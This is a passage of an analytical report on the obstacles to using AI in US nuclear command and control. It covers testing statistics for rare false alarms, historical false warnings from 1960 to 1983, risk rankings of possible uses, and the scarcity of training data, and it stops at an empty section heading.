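# Obstacles to integrating AI into nuclear weapons systems: testing, data, security and institutional resistance

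## What nuclear command and control does and where AI is already used

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, computers, networks, people and procedures through which a state's leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The public literature describes the American version in the most detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across the armed services and several commands. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. Machine learning is now common in the rest of the US military but much less so in the most sensitive parts of NC3. Specialists offer several reasons: attacks are too rare to test against, there is little data to learn from, nobody can fully prove how a learned system will behave, supply chains are insecure, the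 equipment is old, the approval rules are strict, and the people in charge are cautious. The importance of each reason depends on what the software would do.

### Five functions and a double requirement

The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, lists five functions of NC3. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, builds on that list. Detection, warning and attack characterisation means noticing a launch and working out what is coming and where it is heading. Adaptive nuclear planning means preparing strike options and revising them as a crisis unfolds. Presidential conferencing connects the President with advisers and commanders. The other two functions are receiving and executing presidential orders, and managing and directing the forces day to day.

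The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* divides NC3 differently from the Review. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives the Handbook's five headings as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. "Situation monitoring" is much broader than "warning" because it includes commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. A program that summarises foreign news for intelligence staff would fall inside NC3 on the Handbook's list and arguably outside it on the Review's. Most NC3 systems also carry conventional military traffic, which makes the boundary even less clear. Claims that AI is or is not "in" nuclear command therefore depend partly on where that boundary is drawn.

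All five functions must meet two requirements, which officials together call always/never. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President properly orders their use, and they must never work otherwise, whether by accident or on an unauthorised order. Nuclear surety, the official programme that keeps the weapons safe, secure and under control, is meant to meet both requirements.

The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. Most US nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that block arming until the correct code is entered. Hays points out that the designers of these locks deliberately slowed the process to leave room for a last human check. Software that sped up this step would serve "always" but weaken "never". A tool that improves speed or accuracy on average may therefore still not belong in NC3, because a good average can hide a rare failure to meet the requirement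 that matters more.

### From a heat signature to an order

Hays follows a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American system, and other public accounts describe the equipment involved. The first sign is heat from the rocket's exhaust, which Space-Based Infrared System satellites watch for from geosynchronous orbit. According to Cortino and Murphy, they detect a launch within minutes of liftoff. Software does the initial sorting. The Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s already used automatic recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter.

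Large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom pick up the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for an attack from a submarine.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the system generates an alert automatically when the processed data cross a preset threshold, for instance a strong thermal signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the United States, they add, this happens only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, a requirement specialists call dual phenomenology. Heat and radar reflections are physically different, so a fault or a trick that affects one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other. In Hays's slightly different account,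 a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the President. Both accounts could be right if the system has several levels of alert, but neither states this explicitly.

The data then go to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places its centre at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where it collates warnings from satellites and ground sensors. Algorithms merge the feeds and characterise the threat. People make the judgements from this point on. Officers at the command centres, including the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, compare the alert with other sources and decide whether to pass it up the chain of command.

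A warning of attack moves up the chain of command through a series of conferences held over secure lines. Participants in the initial conference assess the warning data. If the signs of attack grow stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the most senior leaders to confirm the details and coordinate a response. Escalation is not automatic. In 1979, when a training tape set off a false warning, the participants stopped at the initial stage.

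Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense, the President hears how likely nuclear use is to achieve its objectives and what its diplomatic and legal implications would be, and considers the advice of the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders. Saltini and colleagues list software that supports such decisions by laying out options and their consequences under time pressure. Most of the options come from a library of plans that military staff prepared long in advance.

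If the President chooses to strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card he carries or keeps nearby. The National Military Command Center then puts his order into an emergency action message, which is short and encrypted. Software can compose this message within moments, but only after he has decided. The message travels by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators, and two people must independently confirm it and act on it.

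People therefore control every irreversible step, and the software that handles the order only carries out their decisions. Software at the start of the chain has a subtler influence, because it discards most of the raw data, then merges and labels the rest, before anyone confers. The President decides whether to approve a strike using the resulting picture, which no one in the conference could reconstruct by hand in the minutes available.

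### Rules, learned behaviour and language models

Writers use the term "artificial intelligence" for very different kinds of software, which is partly why they disagree about whether NC3 already contains AI.

A rule-based system follows explicit rules written by people. A warning system, for example, might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and its track fits a ballistic path. An engineer can open the program, find the rule and change it. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning relies on such software, and that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

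A learned system takes its behaviour from data. Engineers supply many examples, such as sensor recordings labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Mishra and Reiner describe rule-based systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but a trained network can be just as repeatable if its internal numbers stay fixed. A learned system differs because its engineers did not write the rule it follows, and they cannot simply read that rule in the finished program, which has no line stating what a missile looks like.

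A language model is a learned system trained on very large amounts of text that answers in words. It can summarise reports, draft a plan or argue for a course of action, which are all tasks whose rules no programmer could write out. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

Engineers both verify and validate software. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A program can pass the first check and fail the second if its specification left something out. Suppose a specification calls for an alert whenever two sensors report a rising heat source within ten seconds of each other. Engineers verify the program by showing that it does exactly this for every possible pair of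 reports. They validate it by checking, for example, that it gives no alert when sunlight glints off high cloud and that it still works when one satellite is failing.

Testers can rely heavily on verification for a rule-based system. A learned system that recognises missiles has no complete written definition of a missile to check against, so testers must rely mostly on validation, which requires realistic test cases.

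### What is in use today

Work on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an American air-defence network, began in the early 1950s, before any country had an intercontinental missile. Its computers processed radar data, tracked aircraft and guided interceptors towards them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the Air Force completed in 1961, added automatic signal processing to identify possible launches in cluttered radar returns, a task Hays calls too difficult for unaided human operators. Nuclear warning was automated because people could not do the job otherwise, and nobody in the present debate proposes removing that automation.

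The best-known recent addition is Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. According to Mishra and Reiner, Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one operating picture. The data had previously sat in separate systems, so no one at NORAD could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner class Pathfinder as machine learning and report that operators now assess threats faster, but they rely on NORAD's own account and give no figures for how often the combined picture is wrong. Combining sensor data is also a more limited task than declaring that an attack is under way.

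Maintenance is the use that worries people least. Machine-learning systems search records of past breakdowns for patterns that precede a failure, so that technicians can replace a part in time. Mishra and Reiner list this among present uses in nuclear-armed states, along with monitoring, translation and operator training, but the concrete research they cite comes from the US Army and has no particular connection with nuclear forces. Saltini and colleagues mention software that continuously tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, so that nobody has to poll the units by hand. In work closer to the warning mission, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

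The established planning tools are trajectory calculations and launch-planning algorithms that work from fixed flight profiles. Saltini and colleagues predict that machine-learning systems will also generate strike options and re-rank them as new intelligence arrives. They think the integration of advanced AI is very probably already under way, and cite agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories as evidence. OpenAI agreed to let cleared researchers at three laboratories use its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees those laboratories, to evaluate its Claude models in the nuclear domain.

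This is weak evidence for their conclusion. The laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning and command network, and testing what a model knows about nuclear matters is different from connecting it to a command post. Half a year later, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. There may be classified programmes that neither account could cover. On the public record, though, rule-based software does most of the automated work in American nuclear warning, and learned systems have peripheral roles.

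### What commanders plan and what the Pentagon puts first

American officials have grown more willing to talk about AI in NC3. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly and promised only new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. On 26 March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence, submitted written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee that included a section on AI and cybersecurity in NC3. Saltini and colleagues say this was the first time the command had given the subject its own section.

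Cotton told the senators that his command "will use" machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but the details he gave were more modest. He asked for data scientists and for computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear architecture, implying that a gap remained. The most concrete project he named was the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, a cybersecurity trial ordered by Congress. It is meant to provide a common way of detecting intrusions across NC3 sites, whatever hardware they use. For AI in this area he promised only "tailored incorporation", to help staff see what is happening on their networks and respond in time.

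Cotton also committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use, a commitment Congress had echoed in that year's defence authorisation act. Taken literally, "informing" extends the commitment to the warning data as well as the order. In the strict sense, a human in the loop must approve an action before it can proceed, but nobody approves each step by which an algorithm merges radar tracks. Cotton did not say whether an officer's confirmation of the finished assessment would satisfy the commitment, and the answer would determine how much machine-learning software could be used in the warning chain.

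The department does not necessarily share the command's priorities. In a June interview with the online journal *War on the Rocks*, Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for the time being. They said the department was putting its effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. They gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example of nuclear work that continued. Theirs is the opinion of informed outsiders and does not rest on published budget figures, but it agrees with Cotton's testimony, where cybersecurity was also the furthest advanced.

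### Ranking the uses by risk

Two attempts to sort the possible uses by danger help in judging the obstacles. One came from a one-day, unclassified roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held in Washington on 27 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded it. The thirty participants came from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. They discussed definitions, the riskiest points of contact between AI and NC3, how people respond to machines, and China. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises what they said. It contains no votes or individual ratings, so words such as "consensus" reflect the organisers' impression of the discussion.

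Participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and force management, and some thought it would make the weapons safer. They also considered early warning a lower-stakes use, with conventional rule-based software in mind. They considered planning, targeting and decision support riskier. The lower-risk uses differed from the riskier ones in having clear measures of success, real data and time for a person to check the output. Participants grew more concerned when they discussed generative AI, which includes language models. Nobody present knew of an official American method for assessing a proposed use.

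Hays's own, finer classification sorts twelve uses into three risk levels, and he calls the result illustrative. High risk means an error could have catastrophic or irreversible consequences. Medium risk means the software could impair decisions, raise error rates or add instability. Low risk means it has little direct strategic effect.

| Use | Hays's level | What it involves, or how it could fail |
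|---|---|---|
| Executing a strike without human authorisation or veto | High | Launch procedures run, or machine-made strike packages go ahead, without senior review |
| Automated threat assessment and launch-on-warning decisions | High | Opaque or unverified models drive the decision and shorten the time people have |
| Escalation management and decision support in a fast crisis | High | Leaders under time pressure treat recommendations as authoritative |
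| Detecting or countering deception, with automatic retaliation | High | A badly designed trigger causes unintended escalation |
| Rerouting communications during a crisis | Medium | New paths bypass key decision-makers, and authority shifts by accident |
| Help with targeting or allocating forces | Medium | The software misreads intent or sets the wrong priorities |
| Automatic routing of messages and tasks | Medium | Bottlenecks form, or some command posts lose contact |
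| Sorting and ranking information in command centres | Medium | The selection changes how leaders see the situation |
| Monitoring the status of forces, sensors and links | Low | Routine diagnostics for operators |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | Low | Repair schedules for antennas and hardened equipment |
| Environmental and system-health monitoring | Low | Flags anomalies and supports other low-stakes decisions |
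| Training simulators and exercises | Low | Software imitates an adversary |

The levels rank failures by severity, not likelihood, and Hays gives no incident data or probabilities to support them. Several medium entries also include a failure in their descriptions. For example, rerouting communications is rated medium risk because it might cut out a decision-maker, but Hays says elsewhere in the study that rerouting would be a benefit if it reliably kept everyone connected.

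The table has no row for a machine-learning system that merges warning data and leaves the assessment to officers, although Hays names the fusion of warning data as one of the most promising applications of AI in NC3, and Saltini and colleagues expect it to be among the main ones. Such a system does more than sensor monitoring, which Hays rates low, but less than automated threat assessment by an opaque model, which he rates high. The roundtable's criteria suggest that its place in the table depends on whether officers can check the output against the raw satellite and radar data before they have to act. If they can, it belongs near the bottom. In an attack that leaves them only minutes, they may not have time to check, and the same software would belong nearer the top.

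## How much testing a warning system for rare attacks would need

If officers have no time to check a machine's assessment against the raw data, they must rely on what testers learned about the machine beforehand. A warning system can fail by missing a real attack or by raising a false alarm. False alarms are easier to measure because every day without an attack is a chance to test for them, while nobody can stage a nuclear attack to see whether the system detects it. Even so, a trial long enough to show an acceptably low rate of false alarms could take centuries.

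### What a quiet trial proves

Assume that a new warning system's false alarms occur at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance that it runs for T years without one is then e^(−rT). If it does, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is the value of r for which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/T false alarms a year.

After T years without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident that a system's rate is below about 3/T a year. Showing that it averages fewer than one false alarm a century therefore takes about 300 years without one. Several copies of the system could in principle share those years, but test conditions must match those in use. Shorter trials prove little, because a system that averages one false alarm a century has a 90% chance of getting through a ten-year trial without one and a 37% chance of getting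 through a hundred-year trial. If one false alarm occurs during the trial, the requirement rises to about 470 years.

### Two papers from 1993

The standard arguments about testing software for very rare failures date from 1993, when Butler and Finelli, of a NASA research centre, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The paper covers computers that control aircraft, reactors and other dangerous machinery, and also mentions the arming of nuclear warheads. Its example is a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

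Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program's chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

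Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) found similar diminishing returns in the test record of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. The paper cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

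They also asked what someone should believe after watching a program run perfectly. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees no failure for a time T should give even odds that the program will run for another T without failing. By the same formula, being 95% sure that the coming century would pass without a false alarm would require having watched 1,900 years without one. That is far more than 300 because it is a prediction about one particular century, and even a system with an acceptable average rate of false alarms can have one in that century.

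Both papers concern conventional software, but their statistical reasoning applies equally to learned systems because it depends on a program's record of successes and failures, not on how engineers built it. The numbers carry over less directly. One false alarm a century is about one in a million hours, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability, where they accept that experiments can yield results. One in 1,000 years is close to the threshold of what they call ultrareliability, where they consider testing hopeless. A warning system therefore has an easier target than an airliner's flight controls, but it is harder to test in other ways.

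### Ways of shortening the trial

An aircraft manufacturer can build up system-years quickly by flying many aircraft, because each has different weather, pilots and wear. 300 copies of a warning system would likewise need only one year, but as identical programs receiving the same data from the same satellites, they would all give the same answers. If no unusual reflection or falling rocket body appeared that year, none of the copies would have been tested on one. Running more copies adds evidence only about faults that occur separately in each copy, such as failing chips.

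Simulation avoids this problem by generating new data, and can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli concede that accelerated testing works for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them quickly. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing even to their aviation requirement would take only 16 days. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence research laboratory, likewise argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

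In part of a warning system, events arrive slowly compared with how fast a program could process them. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,850 conferences at which American command posts examined sensor readings or allowed for changes to the sensors in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or about seven a day. At that rate, there would be about 770,000 conferences in 300 years. A program that took a tenth of a second for each could process them all in less than a day.

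Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated trials feasible. They added that doubt then moves to the test equipment and the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right. Testers of a warning system would need 770,000 artificial events with the same mixture of weather, satellites, equipment faults and missile tests that the real system would meet, so the value of the trial depends on how realistic the simulated data are. The trial also cannot show how the system would handle an event that nobody thought to simulate.

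Engineers usually know something about a system before the trial, and they can use that evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula shows how much it can contribute. In the simplest version, an observer who gives a program even odds of running for 90 years without failing, and then sees it run for ten years without a failure, will give it even odds of lasting another 100. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the observer's initial belief, so that belief needs good support. Past projects provide only weak support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone who had no prior opinion of it should put its chance of succeeding next time at 11 in 12. Warning systems are built too rarely to accumulate even that record; in 1979 NORAD was using computers that planners had conceived in 1968.

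Past experience is even weaker evidence of reliability when the system is a learned one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs must be before one's record counts in favour of the other. A long record for rule-based warning software is therefore little evidence that a learned replacement will be reliable. They also warn that any repair may introduce a new fault, so testers need a further period of failure-free running before they can trust the repaired program. Retraining a learned system can change all of its internal numbers at once, which makes its earlier record less relevant to the new version.

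Designers can instead try to make failures harmless. In fault-tolerant software, separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If their failures are unrelated, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. To test whether failures are unrelated, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody, so when one team's version fails, another's is more likely to fail too.

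Separate versions of a program still improve reliability. But to find out by how much, testers have to measure how often the versions fail together, and for very rare failures this takes as long as testing a single highly reliable program. British guidelines for nuclear power stations did not let designers assume that software, however good, would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and required separate safety mechanisms as well.

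### Why most alarms would be false

How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. Suppose that nuclear attacks come once in 1,000 years on average, and that a warning system detects 99% of them but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. In an average 1,000 years, it will produce 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1%.

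If engineers cut false alarms to one in 1,000 years, the chance that an alarm is real would rise to 0.99 divided by 1.99, or about 50%. A President who relied on the alarm alone would still be wrong about half the time it sounded. By the 3/T rule, engineers would need about 3,000 system-years without a false alarm to show that the system had reached the new rate.

Nobody knows the true base rate, and it surely changes with events. If a severe crisis raised it to one attack in ten years, about half of the original system's alarms would be real, even with no change to the system. Officers therefore have good reason to weigh political circumstances along with the sensor data. But doing so also makes a false alarm during a crisis more believable, and so more dangerous.

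How often false alarms occur depends on what counts as an alarm. In the same 18 months, Hart and Goldwater found, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about two a week. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, which brings in more senior people. No missile attack conference, the highest level, had ever been held. The illustrative rate of one false alarm in ten years falls between the rates for the top two levels. Even 20 years without a missile attack conference would show only that the rate of false alarms at that level was below about one in seven years.

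### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The example also shows the value of dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking satellite warnings against radar. The original system has a false alarm every ten years, or 100 in 1,000 years. If a radar is added that wrongly confirms 1% of them, only one gets through, the same reduction as making the original system's false alarms a hundred times rarer. If the radar also detects 99% of real attacks, the pair together detects 98% of them, and a confirmed alarm has a chance of about 50% of being real.

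The two-sensor system also needs much less testing than a single sensor of the required quality, but only if testers assume that the satellites and the radar make their errors independently. They can then measure the radar's errors at any time. Showing a rate of one false alarm in ten years for the satellites takes 30 system-years, and showing a 1% false-confirmation rate for the radar takes about 300 trials without an error. Without the assumption, testers can only use trials in which the satellites have already given a false alarm. These come once in ten years, so collecting 300 would take 3,000 years, as long as testing the single sensor.

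The assumption of independent errors is fairly plausible for a satellite and a radar, since sunlight on cloud can resemble a hot exhaust without producing a missile's radar echo. Two learned systems are likely to share weaknesses if engineers train both on recordings of the same few launches or on data from the same simulator. Suppose that one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that always triggers a false alarm in the second. In 1,000 years, the second system then confirms ten false alarms because of the shared weakness and about one more by chance. The share of confirmed alarms that are real falls from about 50% to about 8%.

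| Arrangement | False alarms in 1,000 years | Real attacks detected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, with a false alarm every 10 years | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| One sensor, with a false alarm every 1,000 years | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors, with 1% false confirmation | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| Two sensors, where a tenth of the first one's false alarms always fool both | 11 | 98% | 8% |
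| Two sensors, where half of the first one's false alarms always fool both | 51 | 98% | 2% |

The shares of common errors in the table are assumed, not measured, and the Knight and Leveson experiment is only an analogy because it tested conventional programs. But in this arithmetic, even a small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of a second system. A claim that two learned systems confirm each other therefore needs evidence about the errors they share.

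Requiring confirmation also makes the "always" side of the always/never requirement harder to meet. The pair of sensors misses 2% of attacks, whereas one sensor missed 1%, and officers must wait for the second sensor to report. According to Hart and Goldwater, the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did, using up part of an already short warning time. A second sensor also can't help if something goes wrong after the two sets of data are combined, as happened in June 1980.

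### Four false alarms and what caught them

The best-known false alarms all came from conventional equipment and software, not machine learning. They show what kinds of fault a trial before deployment can and cannot find.

On 5 October 1960, signals from an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. The stated certainty was 99.9%, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The error was quickly understood, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made an attack hard to believe. The certainty figure evidently did not account for the Moon, and the same designers would probably have left it out of a simulated test too. A few weeks of live running with the alarm disconnected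 would probably have exposed the fault, since the Moon rises almost every day.

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the President when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Hart and Goldwater list the episode among the threat assessment conferences, so it went beyond the initial stage, where some accounts say it ended.

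According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack, used for testing NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live warning display. The press blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators had been unable to reproduce the failure in four months. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. A longer trial would not have prevented the accident, because testing on the live system made it possible. The Air Force instead spent $16 million on a separate test site. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, judged that this type of failure was preventable and that the new site should stop it from recurring.

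On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The error came from a device that prepared NORAD's data for transmission to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty component was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Officers soon recognised the error because the satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts had different figures.

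The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it returned on 6 June. Engineers had added a software check to catch it by then, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, records that the check did not work. Brown later reported that NORAD could not make the suspected 46-cent chip fail again in tests, so an endurance trial would have had little chance of finding the fault in advance. But a tester who deliberately corrupted a message would have found that the receiving displays accepted it. GAO attributed the failure to insufficient checks on outgoing messages. GAO (1985) told Congress that false events continued after the repairs.

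On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites falsely reported five American missile launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high cloud at an unlucky angle. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, recount that the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, faced a siren, a flashing red screen and a confidence rating of "highest". He put the odds of a real attack at 50:50, felt that something was wrong, and reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later said that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles. Even a full year of live running could have missed this fault, because the angle of the Sun changes through the year and the cloud also has to be in the right place.

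A longer trial would therefore probably have caught the Moon echoes and possibly the sunlight, but probably neither of the NORAD computer failures. Officers exposed the errors in 1979 and 1980 by checking information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system, especially the direct readings from the sensors. That safeguard worked because they could see those readings and were willing to doubt the display. If a learned system merged all the feeds and showed officers only its conclusion, they would lose this independent check.

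GAO warned that some other kinds of false alarm could recur because no system can cover every exception. In October 1979, a radar mistook a rocket body falling from orbit for a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and the possible impact area calculated for one of them included part of the United States.

### The case that better AI would reduce false alarms

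Machine learning has the most to offer in reducing errors in telling missiles from other objects. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to deal with. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for patterns that point to faulty equipment. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation has already made airliners and nuclear power stations safer, and that, used properly, it could give leaders more time to decide.

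Past false alarms suggest where such tools would help. A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit cloud might have rejected the signals of September 1983, and one trained on echoes from the Moon might have done the same in 1960. Both would have needed someone to collect the right examples first. A classifier would have been of little use in November 1979, because the data came from a simulation that engineers had built to resemble an attack. Fault-detection software might have flagged the random 2s of June 1980, but Strategic Air Command used a simpler remedy. It told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

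Agahi reports no measured false-alarm rates for any of these tools. In the one-sensor example, a filter that removed nine out of ten false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 9%, if it never removed a real one. That condition is the hardest to test. To show with 95% confidence that a filter passes at least 99% of real attacks, testers would need to run it on about 300 real attacks without a miss. They have no data from real attacks, so they would have to use test launches and simulations.

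## Why there is so little data to learn from

The lack of real attacks is a problem for building a learned system as well as for testing it, because the system needs examples to learn from. Sensor data are plentiful. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes General Cotton as saying in November 2024 that he wanted AI to save terabytes of data that his command would otherwise lose. Ground truth, meaning recordings of the event that matters with confirmed labels, is much scarcer. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists a lack of good-quality data among the factors that could slow the adoption of AI in the nuclear domain. The shortage is more severe for some uses than for others.

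### What each use has to learn from

| Use | Examples on record | How people find out the right answer | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Repair logs and equipment readings | Technicians inspect the part | Failures of parts that seldom break |
| Missile detection | Test flights and space launches | Analysts identify the launch afterwards | A large nuclear attack |
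| Strike planning | Data on forces, distances and flight times | Calculations and exercises | The enemy's response |
| Predicting an adversary's intentions | A few crises, each different | Archives, often decades later | A decision to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state |

Maintenance has the best data because every repair adds a labelled example. Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force told a 2025 symposium, which TWZ attended, that AI could find trends in historical data and help plan maintenance of NC3 systems. Rose was describing an intention and gave no results.

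Developers of missile-detection systems have good data on single launches. A space rocket or a test missile gives off much the same heat as a missile fired in war, so a classifier can learn from real examples what a rising rocket looks like. But tests usually involve one missile or a few, launched from known sites in peacetime. In a large attack, hundreds might rise at once from silos and submarines while the enemy jammed the sensors. The existing data contain little that would help a system recognise such an attack.

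Planning software would need data on both sides' forces, geography and likely threats. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted these data to rest on ground truth rather than theory. Staff cannot check a forecast of how an enemy would respond to a nuclear strike the way they can check a flight time or a fuel load.

An adversary's intentions are the hardest thing to learn from data. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Most datasets of past conflicts held dozens or at best hundreds of samples, while they would have liked tens of thousands. Weather forecasting is different, they argue, because even a rare cyclone is an extreme form of an ordinary storm. Governments have also collected very little systematic data on what calms a crisis, so a system trained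 on existing records would have far more examples of what causes war than of what prevents it.

More records would help only up to a point, because some events depend on one person's impulsive or hidden decision. The study's example is the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring, whom no intelligence service had reason to watch. Two successes it mentions were easier to predict. Raven Sentry, a US military system, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, which were frequent enough for it to learn from. The company Rhombus Power reportedly foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but troops had gathered at the border for months beforehand, whereas a state that keeps its missiles ready to fire can launch them without such a build-up.

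General-purpose language models weaken part of this argument. They don't need a special dataset of nuclear crises, because their training text already includes histories and memoirs, and developers can score their forecasts on frequent events such as elections and ceasefires. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected the next generation of AI to improve strategic warning considerably. But a good record on elections is weak evidence that a model can predict nuclear decisions unless the two are predictable in the same way, and there are no nuclear attacks on which to test that assumption.

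The availability of data cannot fully explain which uses have advanced, because the uses with the best data are often also those where mistakes do the least harm. Maintenance, for example, has good data and low stakes. Missile detection also has fairly good data, in the record of past launches, but mistakes there could be catastrophic. It has still relied on automation since the 1960s, which suggests that usable data can outweigh high stakes, at least for a narrow task whose result officers check.

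### Data that agencies cannot share

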